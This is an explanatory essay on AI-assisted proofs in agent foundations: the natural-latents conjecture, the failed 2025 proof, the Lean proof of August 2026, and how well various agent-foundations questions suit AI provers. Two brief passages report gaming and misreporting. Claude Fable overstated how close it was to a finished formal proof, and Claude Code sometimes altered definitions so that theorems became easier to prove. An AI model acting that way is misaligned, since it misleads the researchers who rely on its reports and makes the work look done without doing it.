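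Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ*, studied how many unknowns and how high a degree an equation needs before the whole-number problem becomes undecidable. They developed their proofs on paper and in a proof assistant at the same time. This way of working could also suit agent foundations, where definitions often change.

Fortnow lists eight other families of results from the October release under logic and computability. One is about pure type systems, a family of formal languages related to the logic of proof assistants such as Lean. The result is that if every expression in such a language can be simplified to a final form in at least one way, then every way of simplifying any expression in that language eventually ends.

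## What happened when AI was used on a conjecture from agent foundations?

In August 2026 David Lorell announced that, with the help of language models, he had found a Lean proof of a conjecture about natural latents. He and John Wentworth had offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025. They published a proof in August 2025, but two other researchers found that it was wrong. The conjecture comes from agent foundations, but it can be stated as precisely as any problem in information theory.

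### Natural latents

In a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, measuring any one part gives a good estimate of the temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one part by studying those in a distant part. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call the first property redundancy and the second mediation, and they define a natural latent as a variable with both.

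A variable can have one property without the other. The exact bias of a die accounts for all the information that one set of rolls gives about another, but no finite number of rolls is enough to determine it exactly. A constant is trivial to work out from any part of a system, but it accounts for none of the information that one part gives about another.

Wentworth and Lorell want to know when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X and Y, but explain them with different hidden variables. X and Y are independent given either variable. The question is when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. This matters for alignment if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI.

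Alice has this guarantee if she can compute her variable from X alone and also from Y alone. Once Bob's variable is fixed, X and Y are independent, so the value computed from X is independent of the value computed from Y. But these two values are always equal, so Alice's variable is independent of itself and can't vary. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

The converse is also true. Bob could use X as his hidden variable, because nothing about X is left to explain once he knows it, or he could use Y. Alice's variable must be a function of whichever he chooses, so she must be able to compute it from X alone and from Y alone.

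### Stochastic and deterministic versions

Few real variables satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theory needs a way to measure errors. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1. H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. The conditional mutual information

$$I(A;B\mid C)=H(A\mid C)-H(A\mid B,C)$$

is the amount that B tells about A to someone who already knows C.

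For a latent Λ, the mediation error is I(X;Y|Λ), the information that X and Y still share once Λ is known. There are two ways to measure the redundancy errors:

$$\text{stochastic: } I(\Lambda;Y\mid X),\; I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)\qquad\quad \text{deterministic: } H(\Lambda\mid X),\; H(\Lambda\mid Y).$$

The stochastic errors are zero if either observation alone gives as much information about Λ as both together. The deterministic errors are zero only if either observation alone determines Λ. H(Λ|X) exceeds I(Λ;Y|X) by H(Λ|X,Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing both X and Y.

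Wentworth and Lorell announced their first proof in the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), and a reader of the post gave an everyday example. In a cold bathroom the mirror fogs up and a person gets goosebumps. If both happen at about the same temperatures, one can learn nearly as much about the temperature from the mirror alone as from the mirror and the skin together. Temperature is then approximately a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because nobody can read the exact temperature off a foggy mirror. Whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, however, is a deterministic natural latent, or close to one.

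The guarantee for Alice and Bob needs the deterministic version. If we attach a random number to a stochastic natural latent, the result is still a stochastic natural latent, but Bob has no way of knowing the random number. For a latent Γ of Alice's and a latent Λ of Bob's, the approximate guarantee is

$$H(\Gamma\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y).$$

Suppose, for example, that Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only this batch has about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The two batches are independent given the bias, so someone who knows only the bias also has at most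 about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first.

### The conjecture and the bounty

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. If some latent has all three stochastic errors at most ε, then another should have all three deterministic errors at most a small multiple of ε. On April 21, 2025, they offered $500 for a proof. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would be enough, but it had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. They were also willing to pay something for a convincing counterexample.

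Wentworth and Lorell wanted the theorem because it would let them use the cleaner definition without making their theory less general. The forum version of *Natural Latents* explains that an earlier draft of the paper used stochastic latents, which led to an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. Deterministic latents gave a simpler account, but Wentworth and Lorell worried that such latents might be too rare to describe real systems. Stochastic latents are also easier to find in data, since one can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

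If the errors are exactly zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. The possible values of X and Y fall into separate blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. For example, if X and Y are 20-bit strings whose first ten bits always match and whose other bits are all independent, the label is the shared ten bits.

When small errors are allowed, the blocks are no longer clearly separated. In 1,000 rolls of a die, the first 500 and the last 500 each give a reliable estimate of the first digit or two of its bias, but the later digits of each estimate are noise. Keeping more digits lowers the mediation error but makes the latent harder to recover. A proof along these lines would have to find a cutoff that keeps both errors small for every distribution.

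Readers proposed several ways to choose the cutoff. One gave an outline to Google's Gemini, which couldn't turn it into a proof.

### An example with two bits

Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.1. Y leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X, so X and Y share 0.53 bits of information. Now let the latent be either X or a blank, chosen by an independent fair coin flip.

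When the latent is blank, X and Y still share 0.53 bits, and when it shows X they share none, so the mediation error is half of 0.53, about 0.27. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about the latent from Y, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is about 0.23, because someone who knows only Y lacks half of the 0.47 bits.

The half-blank latent is not deterministic, because knowing both bits doesn't reveal whether it is blank. The two simplest replacements are X itself and a constant. Once X is known, the two bits share no further information, but seeing only Y leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X. A constant leaves no uncertainty, but it explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that X and Y share.

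| Latent | Kind | Mediation error | Error from X alone | Error from Y alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or a blank, half the time each | stochastic | 0.27 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| X itself | deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A constant | deterministic | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0 | deterministic | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Mostly the shared value, or a random bit if X and Y differ | stochastic | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

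(Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

X itself has a slightly lower total error than the half-blank latent. But the bounty's problem statement uses the largest error, which is 0.47 for X and 0.27 for the half-blank latent. The latent that indicates whether both bits are 1 has a lower largest error than either, at 0.23.

The last row gives a much better stochastic latent. If the bits agree, it equals their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. If they disagree, it is a random bit. Its total is 0.27, while the lowest total for any deterministic latent is 0.47, achieved by X itself. Randomness helps here by a factor of about 1.7. The conjecture is that it can never help by more than some fixed factor, however complicated X and Y are.

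### The first proof

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem and announced a proof in August 2025, with a bound of 9ε. The proof begins by resampling the latent, which means replacing it with a new one drawn from the old one's distribution given Y. In the two-bit example, the new latent is blank half the time and otherwise shows a guess at X that matches Y with probability 0.9. The error from Y alone falls to zero, because X now gives no information about the latent beyond what Y gives. The error from X alone rises from 0 to 0.11, and the mediation error rises from 0.27 to 0.37.

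The proof then considers latents for which reducing one error would increase another. Among those with no error from Y, it shows that if two values of the latent can occur with the same value of Y, they give the same probabilities for X. Merging them therefore doesn't increase any error. After all such mergers, each value of Y occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is deterministic. One author commented that they found this by playing with the algebra of the optimum, and that the merging works only after resampling.

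The argument depended on resampling not making the errors much worse. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) offered a proof of this as a separate lemma, using the same trick as the half-blank latent. If a latent shows its value with a small probability z and is otherwise blank, its redundancy errors shrink by the factor z, both before and after resampling. So if the lemma failed for any latent, it would also fail for one with arbitrarily small redundancy errors, which meant the proof only had to cover small errors. For these, it replaced the KL divergence, the usual measure of difference between distributions, with a squared distance, so that it could compare distributions using ordinary geometry. Three steps, each of length at most √ε in suitable units, cover a distance of at most 3√ε, so the squared distance is at most 9ε.

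### The flaw

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as a project at Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations. The announced proof appeared just before they started, so they studied it instead, hoping to improve the bound. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure of it.

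The mistake is in the step from small errors to squared distances. That approximation works when, for each outcome, the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1. Showing the latent less often makes the probabilities smaller but doesn't change their ratio. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, scaling by a thousandth gives 0.0004 and 0.0001. The difference is tiny, but one number is still four times the other, so the terms the proof left out matter as much as before.

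The lemma itself is false, and no larger constant would make it true. Harwood and Gillen first found a case where resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. With Lorell's help, they then found cases where the factor grows without limit. One of these uses probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹.

In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, its authors say that they had seen similar counterexamples earlier in their own numerical work but attributed them to rounding errors. One of the Dovetail pair made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. The pair switched to an arbitrary-precision program, found that it sometimes lost precision without warning, and switched again to Mathematica.

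A proof assistant would have caught this error, because a false lemma has no valid proof. It would have required an explicit bound on the terms left out when one expression was replaced with an approximation. But formalizing the argument in 2025 would have been a lot of work, and two careful readers found the error in a few days.

The authors soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The theorem about Alice and Bob was unaffected, since it doesn't use the conjecture, but they could no longer be sure that deterministic latents exist wherever stochastic ones do. According to an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the problem is still open.

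### A partial repair and a numerical search

Within days or weeks, a language model helped with a replacement for part of the lemma. The authors describe "some back and forth last night with an LLM", which they do not name, and then give a short proof. Let P be the true joint distribution of X, Y and the latent. Let Q be the distribution after redrawing the latent from X alone, S the distribution after redrawing it from Y alone, and R the result of doing first one and then the other. They proved that

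$$D(P\,\|\,R)\;\le\;D(P\,\|\,Q)+D(P\,\|\,S),$$

where D is the KL divergence. The two terms on the right are just the two stochastic redundancy errors.

The proof takes two steps. First, D(P‖R) equals D(P‖S) + D(S‖R), which follows by rearranging the definitions. Second, D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q), because averaging two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. A broader version of the claim, for other patterns of dependence, failed when Lorell tested it numerically.

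This inequality limits how far two rounds of redrawing can move the original distribution. The failed lemma concerned the errors of the redrawn latent, so the new result could not directly replace it. The authors hoped it would still help them repair the theorem's proof, but according to a note now at the top of the August post, they couldn't. They said the episode slightly raised their estimate of how useful such models were to them.

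Harwood and Gillen then searched for counterexamples by computer. When X and Y are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, they found that the best deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic total. The ratio peaks when Y differs from X about 11% of the time, where X itself and a constant are about equally good. They had an almost complete proof for these equally likely bits. They also spent tens of hours searching over more general bits and three-valued variables and found no higher ratio, but they warned that their optimizer often got stuck.

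They also tried to prove the conjecture using only three deterministic latents: a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. The proof would work if one of these always had an error within a fixed factor of the best stochastic latent's. A reader pointed out that this is false, using an example like the 20-bit strings that share their first ten bits. For those strings, all three latents have an error of ten bits, while a latent consisting of the shared ten bits has an error of zero.

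In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen wrote of the conjecture that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two", and it was resolved seven months later.

### The proof of August 2026

Lorell announced the new proof on August 11, 2026, after about a month of trying different ways to combine leading language models with Lean. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for every pair of variables X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic function Γ of the pair satisfies

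$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\;C\,\big[\,I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)+I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)\,\big]$$

for every latent Λ. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771.

Lorell did not name the models or say which ideas came from them, so it is unclear how much of the argument came from a person. He also didn't write the proof out in prose, joking that it was unfit for company. When a reader asked why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove, Lorell had no explanation and said he hadn't studied the proof's details closely.

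A constant of 1,771 proves that a universal bound exists but has little practical use. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, and the theorem allows deterministic errors of up to 5,313ε. The bounty was for a bound of 2ε or 3ε. When X and Y are single bits, a constant latent already has an error of at most one bit, so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic errors total less than 0.0006 bits. In the two-bit example, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 886 bits, but using X itself as the latent gives an error of 0.47 bits.

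Several people checked whether the Lean proof was of the intended statement. The most convincing check came from a reader who had formalized the conjecture by hand before the announcement. This reader wrote a little code to connect the two versions and ran the result through Comparator, lean-eval's checking program, and it passed. Because a person had written the target statement without seeing Lorell's, nobody had to rely on a model's output to know what had been proved. Another reader had two models inspect the code, which is weaker evidence because both might miss the same error.

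Others had tried the same thing and failed. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable in the background, and the model eventually reported a proof with a large constant. When the model was asked to formalize the proof, it kept finding and fixing flaws, dozens in all, while predicting that it needed only a couple more sessions. The researcher gave up after a week. It is hard to tell whether Lorell succeeded because of a better method, a better model or more persistence.

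### Lowering the constant

Readers soon improved the result, again with AI. One used Fable to reduce C to 698, and a later contribution lowered it to 96. With C = 96, the theorem is informative for single bits when the stochastic errors total less than about 0.01 bits.

These changes needed checking too. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the code for the 698 bound for a reader and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the new number appeared in an intermediate result, while the main theorems that other projects would import still used 1,771. Both results were true, but someone who knew only the headline would have been wrong about the bound in the main theorems.

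A contributor posted a lower bound of 1.948, so the true constant is above the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen had found and the roughly 1.84 that Lorell had expected. Their searches correctly suggested that a bound exists but missed the worst cases. Lorell still hopes for a proof with a constant between 2 and 5, mainly because a proof that gets close to the best possible constant is more likely to explain why the theorem is true.

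GPT-5.6 did most of the work on an extension to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. The person directing it had read the formal definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that the theorem covered latents recoverable from all but one of the observations. The intended theorem was about latents recoverable from any single observation. Lean could not detect this mismatch, because the first theorem was correct. An updated version covers both kinds of latents and everything in between.

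### A stronger conjecture that fails

One contributor disliked adding the three errors together, because a deterministic latent could then make up for worse mediation with better redundancy. The contributor wanted a theorem that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one that mediates at least as well and has redundancy errors at most a constant times larger.

Claude Opus 5 refuted this with the latent from the two-bit example. If the latent shows X only 1% of the time, its mediation error is 99% of 0.53 and its redundancy error is 1% of 0.47. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53, which is slightly too high to qualify. Every other deterministic latent on these two bits has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.47, or 100 times as much. If the latent shows X 0.1% of the time, the factor is 1,000, and showing X even less often makes the factor arbitrarily large.

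The failure depends on allowing no increase in the mediation error. If we allow a small fixed increase, the constant latent qualifies once the original is blank often enough, and this family of examples no longer gives an unlimited factor. The conjecture fails because a stochastic latent can mix two deterministic ones by a coin flip and so reach any compromise between their errors, while deterministic latents can reach only finitely many. The contributor accepted the counterexample and started on a weaker version of the conjecture.

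### Which steps AI took over

Wentworth and Lorell chose the question because it was blocking their other work, and their definitions of mediation and redundancy came from years of thinking about abstraction.

They nearly changed those definitions after the first proof failed. One idea was to count only errors in an agent's predictions about X and Y, and to ignore errors about the latent itself. Harwood or Gillen asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial. It does, because redrawing the latent from X doesn't change the probabilities of X and Y, so the error would always be zero. They agreed that this form wouldn't work. Lean would have accepted the new definition, and a prover could then have proved this trivial form of redundancy for any latent.

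People did most of the conjecturing. They proposed the original statement and gathered the evidence for it, but Claude's counterexample shows that a model can also help decide which neighboring statements are worth trying to prove. In the same comment as the counterexample, Claude suggested a replacement statement that weights the mediation error differently from the redundancy errors.

AI helped most with the proving. Two people who knew the subject well had spent four months on a proof that failed, and two others had worked on the problem part time without success. Lorell, using models and Lean, needed about a month. Much of the later progress on the constant also came from models.

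Lean's kernel checked the steps of the argument, work that in 2025 had taken two researchers about 20 hours and several more days. People still had to check the theorem statements, and twice they or their models found that a correct theorem was weaker than someone had thought.

People have barely begun to interpret the successful proof, and it has so far explained little. The failed proof did offer an idea that people could discuss, about which values of a latent can be merged. Opinions differ on how much the theorem matters. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. A year later, one of the people who had used the most computing power to improve it did not consider it especially important for research on abstraction, but had enjoyed the challenge.

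## Are the questions of agent foundations formal enough for AI provers?

Some of the questions are formal enough. The conjecture about natural latents was an ordinary mathematical statement by the time AI helped to prove it, and several other questions about agents are just as precise. But solving some of the field's central problems means finding a definition, and a prover can't start until somebody has proposed one.

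### Altair's argument and its critics

In August 2025 Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations* that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Altair wants to understand something in the real world, whereas a theorem in pure mathematics is valid whether or not it describes anything real. But Altair doesn't run experiments, because the powerful agents in question don't exist and current models, in Altair's view, don't show the behavior that needs explaining. Altair thinks people already have enough information about agents and lack only the understanding, much as the axioms settle whether a conjecture is true before anyone has proved it.

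Altair compares this to the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results without consulting any machine. Two readers, gjm and dsj, corrected the history, pointing out that Alan Turing developed his theory before his practical work on computers. He designed it to answer David Hilbert's question of whether some procedure can decide if any given mathematical statement is provable. To show that no procedure can, Turing first had to define "procedure". An AI prover could attempt the theorem today only because it would start from that definition.

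In the longest reply to *Agent foundations*, an anonymous commenter argued that many ideas make intuitive sense but have no neat formal version, and that computation may be a rare exception. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, the commenter wrote, there are many similar-looking ones that don't, and people can tell them apart only by observation. The commenter also asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about future systems if it explains nothing about people or current models. Another reader, aysja, countered that ideas including information theory and Einstein's relativity began as pure thought. The commenter replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and refined them.

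Altair said there was nothing to test yet, because more than three years of work had not produced a theory that made strong claims. Whether the assumptions matched reality was still a constant worry. This matters for AI provers because a definition that fits nothing real can have just as many valid theorems as one that does. A prover could prove a great many of them, and for now researchers would have only their own judgment to tell them that something was wrong.

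### What researchers report about using models

In March 2026 John Wentworth reported in the forum thread *AI for agent foundations etc* that models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus". David Lorell tried to give them a task about once a day. They often found relevant known facts, and they could write useful code. Occasionally they finished a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

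A reader later asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had changed this. One answer was that Claude Code had dramatically sped up the pair's programming even before Fable, but had mediocre taste, and that models otherwise still served mostly as search engines. Another was that it was too early to tell, that the new models were better at what earlier ones could already do fairly well, and that stress tests were under way.

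The natural-latents proof makes part of the March report out of date, because proving something that experts had failed to prove takes much more than a search engine. But the statement and its definitions already existed, so the proof is not evidence that models had become useful for inventing statements or definitions.

Models may be slow to provide new ideas in settled fields too. In *LLMs in math 2026*, the mathematician Pixton (2026) describes coding as the most straightforward use of models, which can now compute messy examples from a plain-language request. He thinks some of his interactions with models became a net benefit to his mathematical understanding in 2026, but that the benefit is still fairly small.

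Researchers in agent foundations are trying to use AI anyway. Jeremy Gillen, who helped find the flaw in the first natural-latents proof, has joined Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni on a new team at the nonprofit Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that one reason for joining was to use AI to speed up their research, though he isn't sure how much it will help. The team is currently working on concepts, trust, and better foundations for game theory, and its stated aim is to create new theory.

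How much a prover can help depends on what the question already supplies:

| Kind of question | Example | What a prover could return |
|---|---|---|
| A conjecture in settled terms | How long a proof does Löb's theorem require? | A proof, a disproof or an explicit bound |
| A program with definitions but few theorems | How fast does an infra-Bayesian agent learn? | Rates, or a proof that learning is impossible |
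| A question whose answer is a definition | What would happen if a program acted differently? | Consequences of a proposed definition |
| The link from a theorem to a real system | Does a trained model meet the theorem's assumptions? | A theorem that holds if it does |

### Conjectures in settled terms

Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if P is provable, then P is true" into a proof of P. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks how long the proof of P must be when the first proof has k symbols. An explicit bound would help to show how far two FairBots with limited proof searches must look before they cooperate, a question Critch's theorem leaves open. Proofs and their lengths have standard definitions, so a prover could work on Levine's question today.

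While checking the problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of the theorem in Lean, for a specially designed proof system, and have automated writing proofs that particular pairs of programs cooperate.

Another of Levine's problems asks how much one can learn about an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent picks one of two treatments for a patient. The first can work only if the patient has some hidden condition, and the second only if the patient doesn't. An experimenter sets the probability α of the condition and tells the agent what it is. If the agent believes that the treatments cure a fraction p and q of the patients they can work for, it will switch from the second treatment to the first when

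$$\alpha p = (1-\alpha)q.$$

An agent that switches at α = 0.6 must believe that q is 1.5 times p. Richens and Everitt proved that enough tests of this kind reveal an approximate causal model of everything that matters to the agent's payoff, for almost all decision problems of a certain type. Their theorem assumes the experimenter can see the exact probability of each choice. Levine asks how many experiments are needed when the experimenter sees only the choices. Apart from the agent, this resembles an ordinary question about sample size in learning theory.

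### Definitions with few theorems

Infra-Bayesianism, a program associated with Vanessa Kosoy, gives an agent a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, and assigns a loss of 1 to getting wet and 0.4 to carrying an umbrella. Its worst expected loss is 0.6 without the umbrella and 0.4 with it, so it takes the umbrella.

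An agent's regret under a law is the gap between its worst expected loss and the lowest that any policy could achieve. An agent learns a list of laws that might govern the world if its regret under each law tends to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. One of the program's basic theorems is that if some agent learns every law on the list, so does any agent that gives each law a positive prior probability and minimizes its average loss. The proof is short. The second agent's average regret can't be higher than the first's, which tends to zero. If a law has prior probability p, the second agent's regret under that law is at most its average regret divided by p, so this tends to zero too.

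This theorem doesn't show how fast the agent learns. A law with a prior probability of one in a million gets a bound a million times weaker than the average, and the average may fall very slowly. Provers could look for better rates in one class of laws after another. They could also identify classes that no agent can learn, such as worlds where a single wrong move does permanent damage and nothing warns the agent. People would then have to decide what counts as acting well in such a world, since low regret is impossible there.

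The grain-of-truth problem concerns agents that learn about one another. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. This is hard to arrange because the best response for a player who considers every computable strategy may not itself be computable, and an opponent who reasons the same way would then use a strategy the player never considered. A paper by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, listed in *AI for agent foundations etc*, gives a solution for a broad class of games that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. A prover could look for sets of strategies that contain their own best responses even when every player has limited time, or show that there are none.

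### Questions whose answer is a definition

Some of the field's problems concern what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. If a deterministic program choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten takes the ten, it can't take the five, so supposing that it took the five is like supposing that 7 were even. Researchers call such suppositions counterlogicals. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum thread from 2026, one commenter calls them "nonexistent objects" and argues that even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress. The commenter also considers many of the field's other problems either ill-defined or too hard.

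A prover could show that a list of properties is inconsistent. For example, one might want logically equivalent suppositions to have the same consequences, as they do in ordinary probability theory. But within arithmetic, all provably false statements are equivalent. If a program provably doesn't take the five, then "This program takes the five" would have the same consequences as "7 is even", and a theory of decisions needs to distinguish the two. One of these requirements must be dropped, and logic doesn't determine which.

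The definition of an agent is also open. Economists usually define an agent as something that maximizes expected utility. Without further restrictions, this definition includes everything, even a rock, which maximizes the utility function that is 1 if it stays where it is and 0 otherwise. A prover could find this objection almost at once, and similar ones to more complicated definitions.

Levine compares the economists' definition with one from neuroscience, which treats an agent as an active predictor. Let x_t be what the agent observes at time t and z_t the hidden state of the world. The agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to those it wants. In a simple case the two kinds of agent maximize

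$$\text{utility: }\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \log g(x_t)\Big],\qquad \text{active prediction: }\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \log g(x_t)\Big]+\sum_t I(z_t;x_t).$$

An animal whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C will find cold surprising and look for warmth under either definition. The extra term rewards the active predictor for gaining information. Suppose that, just before the end, looking out of the window lowers expected log g by 0.3 bits and gives 0.5 bits of information. The active predictor will look, but the utility maximizer won't, because there is no later observation that the information could help to improve.

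The two definitions therefore disagree, and a prover could work out exactly when. That would help someone who already knew what the definition was for. Levine wants a definition that can be used to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none, and neither of these is enough by itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own code might decide by proving what each action would lead to. *Embedded Agency* by Demski and Garrabrant describes how this can fail. Let A be the agent's choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and let U be the amount it gets. The agent takes the five if it can prove that the five leads to more money, and otherwise takes the ten. One statement that would make it take the five is

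$$P:\quad (A=5\to U=5)\;\wedge\;(A=10\to U=0).$$

The second half looks absurd, because taking the ten-dollar bill obviously pays ten dollars. But suppose that P is provable. Then the agent takes the five and gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if X, then Y" holds whenever X is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten. So if P is provable, P is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. (If the search has a limit, the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem and a large enough limit.)

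Lean's kernel would accept all of these steps. Arithmetic also proves the conditional people expect, A = 10 → U = 10. The two conditionals don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the ten, which is true. The mistake is using the arrow to mean "would". Someone who asks what the agent would get by taking the ten wants the answer "ten dollars", even if the agent is certain to take the five.

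A known repair, called the chicken rule, has the agent check whether it can prove that it won't take one of the bills before it compares payoffs. If it finds such a proof, it takes that bill immediately. If arithmetic proved A ≠ 10, the agent would take the ten, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only true statements, it can't prove A ≠ 10. It also can't prove A = 10 → U = 0, because this and A = 10 → U = 10 together imply A ≠ 10. The agent therefore takes the ten.

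An AI prover could formalize both arguments and test whether the chicken rule still works when the search has a limit. But the rule avoids one misleading proof without defining "would". It also doesn't help an agent that reasons with probabilities and is certain of its own choice, because the expected value of taking the other bill is still 0/0.

### From theorems to real systems

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must do nearly as well as possible under every change in a large family, and someone must tell it which change is in force. Its choice can't affect the other variables that determine its payoff, and the experimenter must know the agent's goal. If the experimenter doesn't know the goal, the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

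A thermostat doesn't meet the first assumption, because if someone connects its output to an air conditioner, it will respond to a cold room by cooling it further. We would need experiments to find out whether a language model meets the assumption. Even if it does, the theorem only shows that one can reconstruct a causal model from its choices, not that the network contains that model in any recognizable form.

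Mathematicians can include part of this gap in the theory by studying a simplified system. In one well-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Levine proposes a one-dimensional version in which a small network learns from examples, with the coin in a random place in a fraction ε of them. The problem is to calculate the probability that the trained network follows the rule "go right" when it conflicts with "go to the coin". This problem is open even for a network with two hidden units. A prover might find the formula, but only experiments could show whether it predicts anything about a large model.

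Critics of agent foundations often regard this gap as the main problem. In the replies to *Agent foundations*, Nate Showell compares the field to string theory and doubts its relevance because it keeps failing to connect its idealized models to real systems. Wyeth offers a modest counterexample. Wyeth predicted from Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction behind AIXI, that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, and they apparently are. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, but the field needs more evidence of this kind, and a prover can't supply it.

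### Can models propose the definitions?

Models could propose definitions as well as theorems. They could generate hundreds of candidate definitions and search for counterexamples to each, more cheaply than any group of researchers could.

Models can invent mathematical objects. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a code that experts found completely new, and most of GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions on AutoformBench introduced new definitions. In those cases, the new objects could be judged by whether they helped prove a given theorem. Researchers who want to define corrigibility have no such theorem. One of Altair's readers, Donald Hobson, observed that an empty Python terminal is in some sense a corrigible AI, because it does whatever one types into it. Most people feel that this misses something, but Hobson found it hard to say what. Until someone can, there is no basis for a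 model to treat the terminal as a counterexample to a proposed definition.

Levine's list includes a case where the purpose of a missing definition is much clearer. In singular learning theory, the local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero, which is roughly like ε^λ. Training can also pause at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. There the volume doesn't shrink to zero, so the definition fails. One candidate replacement counts only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's value, above or below. The hope is that the new coefficient will climb as training moves from one saddle to the next.

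A small example shows a weakness in this candidate. With four parameters, the loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄² has a minimum at zero, and the volume shrinks like ε². For the saddle w₁² + w₂² − w₃² − w₄², it shrinks only like ε. The loss equals the saddle's value on a surface through the saddle, and the points counted in the volume form a thin layer around this surface. Any saddle has such a surface, however many parameters there are, so the candidate can never exceed 1 at a saddle and has little room to increase. A model could run checks like this on a long list of candidates, because people have said what the definition should achieve.

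Some evidence suggests that models can help formulate problems. In July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in a single night. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were well-posed, really open and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and those that passed became the basis of a public collection. Levine doesn't report how many passed, and a model's opinion that a problem is relevant is weak evidence that solving it would help. In the work on natural latents, Claude Opus 5 refuted a proposed strengthening of the theorem and suggested another statement to try. In both cases, the models started from concepts that people had already defined.

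*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's funding proposal on Manifund, reports that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The resulting proof doesn't help when the main question is what the definition should be. The proposal also concedes that the field currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs.

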